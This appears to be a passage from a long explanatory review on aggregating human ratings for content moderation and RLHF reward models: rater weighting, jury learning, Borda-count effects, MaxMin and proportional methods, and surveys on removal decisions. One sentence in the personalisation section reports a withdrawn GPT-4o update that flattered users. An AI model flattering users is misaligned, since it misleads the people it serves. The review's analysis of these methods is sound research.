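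Stability is also a poor test of good faith. A bot that approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is highly predictable, and so is a person whose prejudice follows the same divide. The researchers capped the weight at 10,000. A rater whose typical error is 0.3 has a weight of about 11, so a perfectly predictable bot could count as much as 900 such raters. A platform using this method would need a much lower cap and a separate way to detect bots.

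The method also protects only the kinds of dissent that the viewpoint scale can represent. Suppose a member of the small religious group has errors of 0.2 on 90 ordinary notes and 0.9 on ten notes about their religion, which they know more about than other raters do. Those ten notes raise their average squared error from 0.04 to 0.117, which reduces their weight on every note by about two-thirds.

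The researchers prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of this type, but only if raters are honest. They leave open how people would behave under the new rule. Contributors who understood it might vote along party lines on every note because that would make them easier to predict.

### Comparing raters with themselves

There is still a good case for filtering out some raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets of the kind used for RLHF. In one, 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A rater's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

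Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out, and keeping everyone would make the labels more permissive. Inconsistency had little connection with raters' demographics or politics, so filtering by it is less likely to remove a particular group than filtering by agreement.

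The 18.6% may not all be improvement, since removing people at random would also change some close votes. A rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent without reading carefully, which may partly explain why consistent raters seemed stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say that it is still unknown whether this filtering produces better reward models, and that consistency checks miss people who misunderstand the question in the same way every time.

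Even so, this check is much safer for minorities than consensus-based auditing. It compares each rater's answers with their own earlier ones, so a careful dissenter passes. A company can do it cheaply by repeating a few items, rewording some to make the repetition less obvious.

### Rewarding informative answers

Peer prediction is meant to make honesty the best strategy when nobody can check the answers. In a simple version, raters are rewarded for matching another randomly chosen rater, and rarer answers earn more. Suppose raters call 5% of all posts threats, and 20% of raters would recognise a particular coded threat. Someone who recognises it has a 20% chance of matching if they say "threat" and an 80% chance if they say "acceptable", so a flat reward for agreement would encourage them to say "acceptable". If the reward is instead 1 divided by the answer's frequency across all posts,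 "threat" earns 0.2/0.05 = 4 on average and "acceptable" earns 0.8/0.95 = 0.84, so honesty earns more. But people can also earn the larger reward by agreeing in advance to call their opponents' posts threats.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues developed, also asks raters to predict what others will say. It chooses the answer that is more common than raters predicted. Suppose the 20% who recognise the threat expect 20% of raters to say "threat", while everyone else expects 2%. The average prediction is 5.6%, but 20% actually say "threat", so the method chooses that answer even though most raters disagree.

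This method works well when the minority knows a fact that others don't, but it is riskier with value judgements. If 20% of raters call a harmless religious post abusive out of prejudice, and the rest expect almost no one to do so, the numbers are the same as they would be for an informed minority, and the method selects the prejudiced answer.

Alimohammadi and colleagues cite peer prediction as a precedent for judging raters by something other than agreement with the majority, but they did not test it on Community Notes. To use it, a moderation system would need a reward that volunteers care about, and asking them for predictions would make each rating take longer.

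## Aggregation rules compared

Different aggregation rules can produce opposite decisions from the same votes. In an invented example, 100 people judge three posts, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority.

- **U** expresses an unpopular but harmless view. All 80 majority raters condemn it, and none of the minority raters do.
- **T** is abuse that only its targets recognise. All 20 minority raters condemn it, and none of the majority raters do.
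- **H** is a plain threat. In each group, 95% condemn it.

A good system would keep U and remove T and H. The table shows what four simple rules do to each post, with the rule's score in brackets.

| Rule | U | T | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Removed (80%) | Kept (20%) | Removed (95%) |
| Bridging: average of the two groups' rates, cut-off 60% | Kept (50%) | Kept (50%) | Removed (95%) |
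| Remove whatever most of any one group condemns | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Give the minority 70% of the weight, cut-off 50% | Kept (30%) | Removed (70%) | Removed (95%) |

Majority vote gets both posts wrong, removing the unpopular opinion (U) and leaving the abuse (T) up. Bridging leaves both up, but would remove both if its cut-off were lowered to 50%. The rule that lets any one group remove a post removes both.

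Only the last rule gets all three posts right, but it counts each minority rater as much as nine majority raters, and any 15 of the 20 minority raters can remove a post by themselves. Suppose a fourth post, V, fairly criticizes the minority's leaders. All 20 minority raters dislike it and none of the 80 majority raters do. These votes are identical to the votes on T, so the rule removes V too.

In both U and T, one group unanimously condemns the post and the other sees nothing wrong with it, but the groups are swapped. A rule that uses only each group's rate of condemnation, and treats the groups alike, must give both posts the same result. Counting all votes equally separates them but removes the wrong one. Favouring the minority removes the right one but can't separate T from V. To do better, someone has to decide whose judgement counts on which question, and the votes don't contain that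 information.

Real votes are rarely so clear-cut, and the rules differ most on posts that only one group understands.

### Choosing the jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues developed, asks the operator of a classifier to make this decision openly. It works in three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge any comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past answers and the groups the rater belongs to. It combines a language model with the kind of software that recommends films.
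2. The operator sets up a jury, for example by giving six of its twelve seats to women and three to Black raters.
3. The software draws suitable raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median result.

The operator can also vary the jury's makeup by subject, for instance by seating more women for posts about women's issues. In the example, a jury with eight minority members out of twelve would keep U and remove T. It would also remove V, unless the operator had a reason to seat a different jury for that post.

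Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions missed individual raters' answers by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black raters (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while jury learning was almost equally accurate for both.

The researchers then asked moderators of Reddit and Discord communities to design juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share in the training data. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changed decisions tended to involve more divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed on these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

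This shows that the choice of jurors can matter, but not that the new decisions were better, since the study had no separate measure of harm. Some of the changes may also have come from the model rather than the jurors. Jury learning predicted an ordinary panel's average rating more accurately than the standard classifier did, so the two models would probably have disagreed about some comments even with the same mix of raters.

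The operator defines the groups but can use only the categories the dataset recorded. A small extreme group has no influence unless the operator puts its members on the jury. An operator could also fill a jury with racists, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model would be racist. They recommend that companies publish the make-up of their juries so that users can object.

The method needs a lot of data about raters. The dataset contained 107,620 comments with five ratings each, along with every rater's race, gender, politics and other characteristics. Even so, only 54 Hispanic conservative men had rated comments in the test set. Collecting such details also risks revealing who the raters are.

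### Asking the people a post targets

An operator must work out whom a post might hurt before choosing a suitable jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that step. One of their models predicts which groups a post may harm. Another predicts how a person would rate the post, based on a short description of their background and their experience of online abuse. The system uses these to predict the ratings of people in the targeted group, which the operator can compare with the majority's.

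With the same ratings Gordon and colleagues used, the system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, 22% less than those of a model given no information about the raters (0.76). The error rose to 0.80 on posts that members of the group found offensive. A rating of 1 on this scale means "slightly toxic", so an error of that size can easily change a decision.

Identifying the targeted groups was also difficult. On 100 posts the researchers labelled by hand, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial and nearly a quarter were religious. Coded abuse is probably among the hardest cases because its writers avoid naming the people they mean.

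If the system identified the target of T, it would follow the 20 minority raters and remove the post. Its decision on U would depend on the subject. If U argues for an odd diet, it targets nobody, so the system has no group's ratings to follow. If U says that the majority's religion is false, the system may well treat the majority as the target. All 80 majority raters condemn U, so the rule that removes the abusive post would then also suppress the unpopular view.

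Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement demeans them. This is a good reason to consult them about insults and threats, but a weaker one for letting them rule on criticism of their beliefs. The researchers recommend using the predictions to flag posts for human moderators and to decide where to collect more ratings. A moderator who saw that the targets disagreed with everyone else could ask why, which the software cannot do.

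No one has to choose the groups for each post, but the training data and the raters' questionnaire limit which groups the system can recognise. A small extreme group gains influence only over posts about itself. But a few hardliners may supply most of the ratings the system learns from for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of raters and five random raters judge each comment, 77% of comments have no rater from that group.

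The system may need fewer personal details than jury learning. Three questions predicted individual ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details. The questions covered a rater's race, which social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. But a platform that wants to consult gay or Muslim raters still has to know which raters belong to those groups.

### What ordinary RLHF computes

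A moderator usually decides whether to keep or remove a post, whereas a chatbot can give many different answers. Researchers have analysed this larger choice with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the probability that a random rater prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models follow the rule only roughly.

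The Borda count agrees with majority vote when there are two options but can disagree when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda count picks B, even though most raters prefer A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

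Ordinary RLHF favours B, although most raters prefer A, because nobody ranks B last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and ranks divisive answers lower. This can help a minority that shares a tolerable second choice with the majority. It does little for a view that 20% of raters rank first and 80% rank last, which has a Borda count of 0.2 however much it matters to its supporters.

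Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's answer before they train the reward model. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins both of its contests and B wins only one, so discarding the dissenting votes makes A the new winner.

The result can also depend on how many versions of an answer are in the comparison. If the developer includes four wordings of A and raters have no preference among them, each scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52, so A wins even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for chatbots because language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways.

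Raters may also gain by lying. In the original example with three answers, 60 of every 100 raters favour A. If 21 of those 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall just below 0.6 and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose reading about it is worth minus one point to each of the 80% who don't need it and fifty points to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 9.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it.

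Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but it would also reward exaggeration. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another approach, Nash learning, looks for a mix of answers that raters would prefer to any other mix at least half the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Yang (2025) calculated how far average satisfaction could fall below the best achievable level under different methods. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, it can be far worse or unlimited, depending on which pairs of answers raters compare. These results concern average satisfaction,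 so they don't show how a minority would fare.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the raters' income, affects how they judge the answer. The method can use ordinary comparisons and needs no information about the raters, so its data is among the cheapest to collect of the methods here.

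The test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and hid from the model whether each comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness. When one version of the method was trained on either half alone, differences between the answers explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores. When it was trained on both halves together, these differences explained 53%, so the method detected that the model was missing information.

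The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Using another version of the new method and judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the hidden difference in these tests was between two sets of instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about disagreement between groups of people.

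Of the three example posts, U and T would have a wide range of scores and H a narrow one. A platform could send U and T to human reviewers, but the reviewers could not tell from the range which post was abusive. If the platform instead judged each post by the bottom of its range, the harshest raters would decide, and the platform would remove all three.

This method doesn't require anyone to define groups, but judging by the bottom 1% gives extremists a strong veto. In principle, a group only slightly larger than 1% of raters could block an answer by condemning it. A higher cutoff would make this harder, but it would also give less protection to a small group that had recognised real harm.

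### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a chatbot to satisfy whichever group of raters it currently serves worst. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. At every step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the chatbot's answers for that group.

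To show why this might be needed, the researchers had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the groups' combined choices and varied the groups' sizes:

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At 2:1, the reward model was already no better than guessing for the smaller group. In a test of finished chatbots, also judged by GPT-4, ordinary RLHF at 10:1 beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF achieved 58% and 60%. The researchers used only 50 prompts, so part of the difference may be chance, but the smaller group did better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three pairs of groups they tried.

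*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The study simulated 60 raters who preferred short, detailed or technical answers. Training separate reward models instead of a single one raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the single model was less accurate than chance, so almost any reasonable alternative would have looked good. The study also did not train a chatbot with the reward models.

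Serving the worst-off group works best when the groups' wishes are compatible. In another simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while their method produced short positive ones that suited both groups.

No such compromise is possible for U and T. If the platform removes both posts or keeps both, each group gets its way once. If it keeps U and removes T, which is the right outcome, the minority gets its way twice and the majority never does. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's satisfaction therefore rules out this outcome. The rule would allow it only if its rewards reflected how much more a threat matters to its targets than an annoying opinion does to its readers. Comparisons don't record this, as the Pell Grant example shows.

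The designer chooses the number of groups, and the software assigns each person to one. This avoids asking about race or religion, but the designer has to know which ratings came from the same person and needs enough ratings from each person to find a pattern. In the simulation, the software sorted every user correctly, but real people are less consistent than users GPT-4 simulates from written descriptions.

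A small extreme group can gain a lot if the software gives it its own cluster, because 1% of raters can then have as strong a claim as 60%. If those raters are hard to please, the chatbot's training may concentrate on them. There is also no common scale for identifying the worst-off group. A reward model learns only the differences in score between answers, so the developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

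### Giving each view its share

Proportional methods aim to represent each view according to how many people hold it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does this with several weighted reward models. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, models with 80% of the total weight should favour the first and the rest should favour the second. The developer can train a chatbot on each reward model, then either show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

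The method needs no group labels. It trains one reward model on the raters' vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and readjusts the weights each time. On four datasets, three rated by people and one by other AI models, combinations of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always chose one answer outright. That was a weak baseline, because such a model can't represent a 60 to 40 split. The comparison didn't include an ordinary reward model that predicts the split as a probability.

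Many different populations could produce the same vote shares, so a reward model with 20% of the weight may not represent any real group's opinions across different questions, even if the totals match.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality within a single chatbot. Their method looks at how each answer does against its strongest rival. The share of raters who prefer it in that contest is the most that could have it as their favourite. The chatbot then gives each answer in proportion to this upper limit. With answers A, B and C from the earlier example, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, which happen to match the raters' first choices exactly. The same raters therefore produce three different results, depending on the rule:

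| Training method | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | B |
| RLHF on majority labels, or Nash learning | A |
| Proportional method | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

The table leaves out the penalty for departing from the starting model. With more answers, the limits often add up to more than 100%, and the result is only roughly proportional. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose an answer that beats every other answer in majority votes.

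A test of this trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred ordinary RLHF's recommendation over a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method's recommendation. But RLHF gave some groups' favourite films no chance of being recommended, while the proportional method gave even the worst-represented group's favourite about half its fair share on average.

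The benefit was less consistent when the researchers trained a language model on comparisons made by GPT-4.1. When simulated users differed over the style of answers, the worst-represented group received 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under a common form of preference training. When they differed over the level of expertise, that group received 14%, compared with 13%.

Proportional methods give a small extreme group a small share of the answers instead of a veto. If 5% of raters want a chatbot to insult foreigners, about 5% of its answers might do so. A group can increase its share by misreporting its preferences, and the mathematical limit on this is loose enough that a group of 20% could in theory get its favourite answer up to 60% of the time. In the film test, misreporting gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional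 method that slightly favoured popular films.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest discarding reward models that disagree with the raters unusually often, and they prove that the remaining models can still match the raters overall. But disagreement is a poor test of extremism. Suppose 80% of raters disagree with the other 20% on one question in ten. A model of the majority's views disagrees with a random rater 2% of the time, and a model of the minority's views 8% of the time. A rule that discards any model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one would remove the minority's model, even if its views are harmless. The theorem allows an extra margin for imperfect matching, which could keep that model in.

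The version with several reward models is also harder to supply with data, because it needs more than one rating for each pair of answers. The four datasets had between 3.5 and 10 ratings per pair on average. With four random raters, there is a 41% chance that none belongs to a 20% minority. Kim and colleagues' method needs only one rating per comparison, but it needs enough comparisons to estimate how every answer does against the others.

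Proportional rules don't suit a decision to keep or remove a post. Such a rule would remove U 80% of the time and T 20% of the time, still treating the harmless view more harshly than the abuse. Proportionality makes more sense for a chatbot that can describe several opinions in one reply. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer, or even a refusal, may be better than a proportional one.

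### A different answer for each user

A company can also personalise its model instead of looking for one answer that suits everyone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model trained on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. The paper reports no new experiment but describes several ways to personalise a model, such as storing a compact profile of each user, training a small add-on for each user, or including the user's past conversations in the prompt. It cites one benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

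This solves the problem for many everyday questions. If 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like careful qualifications, each person can have what they want without making anyone else worse off. People with unusual tastes gain most, since they don't need a majority to get what they want.

A post on a social network can affect people who never see it. A personalised filter would hide U from the 80 people who dislike it and show it to the 20 who don't, so its author could still speak but could hardly persuade anyone new. The filter would hide T from its targets but not from anyone else. The people who understood the threat could no longer report it, but someone who shared its author's hostility could still act on it.

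Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which each user's model adapts only within safety limits that are the same for everyone. Someone still has to write those limits for people who disagree about harm. If the limits forbid whatever most people condemn, they forbid U and permit T, just as a majority vote does.

Personalisation needs no groups, because each user's own preferences determine the answers. A small extreme group can't impose its views on other users unless it influences the shared limits, but it can get a model that encourages its members. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles and psychological manipulation but considers them manageable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, which is a reason for caution.

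The method also needs information about every user instead of a sample of raters. A new user has no history, and an existing user's views may have changed. Sharing data between similar users helps with both problems, but it again makes the model's answers depend on what other people prefer. It also helps less for someone with rare opinions, because there are few similar users to draw data from.

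## Asking about harm instead of approval

A company can't always tell an unpopular opinion from a coded threat by votes alone. To help separate harm from dislike, it can ask raters whom a post hurts, how badly, or which rule it breaks, instead of whether they approve of it. But people who agree about which posts are worst often disagree about how bad a post must be before a platform should remove it.

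### What a rater's answer is for

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use raters' answers in three ways and rarely make clear which one they intend. Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. Under the evidence model, raters help establish a fact about the world or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, a representative group decides on the public's behalf, like a small legislature, and the developer has reason to comply even if it disagrees.

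An outvoted answer means something different in each case:

| The rater's role | What an outvoted answer means | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | An error, if the designers disagree with it | Correct it |
| Give evidence about the world | Possible evidence that the majority is wrong | Find out what the rater knows |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Part of the finding | Record how many people share it |
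| Decide for the public | A claim to be heard | Follow a fair procedure |

OpenAI's researchers used the extension model for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and in one of their tests for choosing raters, agreement below 75% counted against a candidate. Anthropic's researchers came closer to the evidence model, because they deliberately left harm undefined and did not filter raters by agreement.

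Mixing the models can produce majority rule without anyone intending it. Suppose a company recruits 100 raters to represent the public, 20 of them from a minority. It then drops anyone who agrees with the designers on less than 75% of test questions. If members of the majority agree 85% of the time and members of the minority 70%, a long enough test removes nearly all of the minority. The company then takes a majority vote among the remaining raters to reduce noise, so the minority has almost no influence on the result. Recruiting a representative group fits the authority model, the test fits the extension model, and the vote fits the search for a single fact.

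Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it, and attributes it partly to such mixtures. It is still unclear how many problems in real systems have this cause. Even the authority model doesn't justify settling everything by majority vote, because part of the case for majority rule is that people who lose one vote may win the next, and a permanent minority has little chance of that.

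Coyne recommends dividing the work by subject. People with relevant knowledge would judge facts, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, a representative panel would decide how a chatbot handles political controversies, and the company would choose the chatbot's style. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each judgement counts. The wording of the question also affects what raters judge. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to extend the designers' judgement, while those asked "Would most people find this offensive?" provide evidence about other people. If raters are told only to pick the less harmful answer, some may apply the designers' standards and others may estimate what most people would think.

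### Separate questions

A company could ask raters whether they dislike a post, whether it breaks a particular rule, and who it hurts and how. In the earlier example, the 80 people who condemned the unpopular opinion would say they disliked it but, if they were honest, couldn't name anyone it hurt. The 20 who recognised the coded threat could name its target and explain the code. A reviewer who had never seen the code could then check their explanation.

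People distinguish between disapproving of a comment and wanting it removed. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed a survey in which 863 registered users judged ten real comments from AOL's website and gave reasons. They chose removal in 34% of decisions, but for 35% of the decisions to keep a comment, they gave a reason such as "toxic but not enough to justify removal". If everyone who chose removal also thought the comment toxic, about 57% of all decisions treated the comment as toxic. A company that asked only about toxicity would have greatly overestimated the demand for removal.

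*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in a controlled experiment. The researchers built four collections of 2,000 items each, one of online comments and one each of pictures of clothing, meals and dogs. For every item, 20 people said whether each of three features was present, such as obscene language in a comment. Another 20 read a rule forbidding those features and said whether the item broke it. Asking about features produced more violations than asking about the rule, although the two methods should logically find the same ones. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

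Some of this gap may come from errors adding up across features. Someone who checks three features per item and wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of questions will find at least one forbidden feature in 14% of harmless items. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when nobody had mentioned a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

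Classifiers trained on the feature answers made more false accusations than those trained on rule judgements. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the rule-judgement labels. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that human judgement doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. Questions about harm and features therefore help explain a decision, but a company should also ask directly whether the post breaks the rule. The direct answer can still be wrong, although the study treats it as correct, because 20 people who don't recognise a coded threat will miss it however the company words the question.

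### Graded scales

Instead of asking whether a comment is hateful, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, asked ten narrower questions, for example whether it insulted, dehumanised or called for violence against a group. They collected answers from 11,143 people about 50,070 comments and combined them into a scale that runs from supportive messages to calls for genocide. For any two neighbouring answers to a question, the model is:

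log(odds of the harsher answer) = comment's severity − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − difficulty of that step

Suppose a comment's severity is 1, the question's difficulty is 0.5 and the step's difficulty is 0. A rater with a threshold of −1 has odds of about 4.5 to 1 of choosing the harsher answer, while a rater with a threshold of +1 has odds of about 0.6 to 1. In the model, this difference comes from the raters, and the comment gets one score. Two raters can therefore disagree and both be reliable, as long as each is consistent.

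This suits a common pattern in which people agree on which items are worse but not on how bad they are. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of AI models for harm to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harmful prompts almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, likewise argues that raters disagree about severity because the judgement is subjective, not because they have failed.

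Like weighting raters by stability, this method works against a rater who is lenient in general but strict about one code that others miss. That rater's answers would fit the model badly, and Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit to remove raters who seemed to give poor answers. They also warn that raters can agree on a biased assessment. The questions also take time. Raters typically needed 49 minutes to rate 26 comments, for which they earned $7, or about 27 cents per comment.

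Language models could answer the questions more cheaply than people, but they use the scale differently. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026, *Rating the Raters*) gave the same questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models put comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but had a much higher threshold for labelling a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. A platform that replaced people with these models would have to recalculate its cut-off for removal.

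### Reports and classifiers that name a rule

A platform can make users name a rule when they report a post. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* tested 54 report forms on 2,936 Americans, each randomly assigned to one form. Adding a text box raised people's agreement that they could fully express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. The box made reporting slightly more work but didn't make people less willing to report again. Showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent, while a menu of rules had little effect on people who already had a text box.

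The experiment measured how fair the forms seemed, not how accurate the reports were. Every post that participants could report broke a rule, so the results don't show whether naming a rule deters people from reporting opinions they merely dislike. People can also pick a false category, as the bloggers behind Operation Smackdown did. In the AOL survey, when sincere users gave one of the five standard reasons for removing a comment, it matched the category the researchers had assigned only 61% of the time. A written explanation gives a reviewer more to check than a category does.

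Classifiers can also identify which rule a comment breaks. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called ModQ on moderators' decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums. One version scores a comment against each of the community's written rules and picks the best match, unless it classifies the comment as safe. Its F1 score for detecting comments that moderators had removed on Lemmy was 0.86. It scored highest on rules against revealing private information (0.97) and lowest on formatting rules (0.76). Its scores were lower for communities and rules that were not in its training data.

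Naming the rule lets the comment's author contest the decision and the moderator check it. It also lets a community compare its written rules with what its moderators remove. But ModQ learnt from moderators' decisions, so it will probably repeat any bias in them. Samory and colleagues note that even expert moderators disagree about whether a comment breaks a rule, and they recommend using the model to assist people rather than replace them.

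Some posts don't contain enough information for anyone to decide. The raters for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for AI models that moderate images and text, had to base their labels on written policy and visible evidence, and they could treat a case as "underdetermined". A company that allowed this answer could keep its raters' guesses out of the training data.

### Review and appeal before training

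A company can also wait before turning a report or removal into a label. Samory and colleagues left out mass removals and comments that Lemmy's moderators later restored. This precaution takes little effort for any platform that records reversed decisions.

However, discarding every disputed case would be a mistake. In *DisaBench*, pairs of raters disagreed about 143 of 525 AI responses, and another rater then judged 57 of those harmful. Keeping only the agreed cases would have lost 57 of the 124 responses counted as harmful, or 46%. The extra rater's judgment doesn't prove that the 57 were harmful, but it shows how much of the possible harm was in the disputed cases.

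Appeals mostly help authors whose posts a platform has removed. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness* points out that people who report a post have few or no ways to challenge a decision to keep it. Appeals can therefore restore an unpopular opinion but rarely correct the label of a threat that moderators missed. They also depend on authors making the effort. If one in ten wrongly punished authors appeals and every appeal succeeds, nine-tenths of these errors stay in the training data. A company would also need to check a random sample of posts that nobody appealed or reported, using reviewers who know the coded language used against small groups.

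### Who decides how bad is too bad

Users, software and professional moderators can apply different standards to the same comments. Barnoy compared the AOL users' decisions with those that the site's AI system and paid moderators had already made. The professionals published five of the ten comments and the AI system published seven, while users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions. The AI system's decisions to publish were provisional, because a professional checked those comments.

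Of the two hate-speech comments, the AI system published one that the professionals blocked, and 58% of users would have kept it. The system held back the other, which the professionals published, and users split almost evenly. Overall, users matched the AI system in 65% of decisions and the professionals in 54%. Random answers with the same publication rates would have matched 56% and 50% of the time, so neither the system nor the professionals were a good substitute for asking users.

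The study used only two comments in each category, so its results can't establish a general pattern for hate speech. The company that runs the comment system also designed the survey, which showed the comments without their context, so users may have misjudged some of them. Users chose 84% of the time to publish comments that revealed private information, perhaps because they couldn't tell what was private. Barnoy doesn't treat the professionals as a gold standard either, since their decisions also reflect the company's policies and concern about risk.

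### What people would remove

Surveys that state the harm directly suggest that people do take it into account. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) showed 16 invented cases to each of 2,564 Americans, randomly varying details such as the topic, the poster and the consequences. Participants chose to remove 71% of the posts denying the Holocaust, 69% of those denying an election result, 66% of those against vaccines and 58% of those denying climate change.

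Compared with no consequences, severe consequences such as deaths made removal of a post 9 percentage points more likely and suspension of the account 19 points more likely. In the election cases, a peaceful demonstration made no difference, and most participants considered it hardly or not at all severe. The poster's identity and party mattered little. But changing the topic from climate change to the Holocaust made removal 13 points more likely, a larger effect than severe consequences had. The researchers told participants what each post had caused, which moderators seldom know.

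Party differences appear mainly in how much people would remove. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans about descriptions of hateful posts. In both parties, more severe language made people more likely to remove a post, and the party of the post's author made no difference. Democrats were generally 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to act than Republicans, and the gap was widest for removing dehumanising posts, at about 25 points. Only Democrats prioritised removing hate speech against Palestinians over hate speech against white people.

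Democrats also underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking Jews. But participants learned from the descriptions how severe the language was, while real users have to judge that for themselves. This may be one reason the author's party and the target's race produced less conflict here than political loyalties did in experiments with actual comments.

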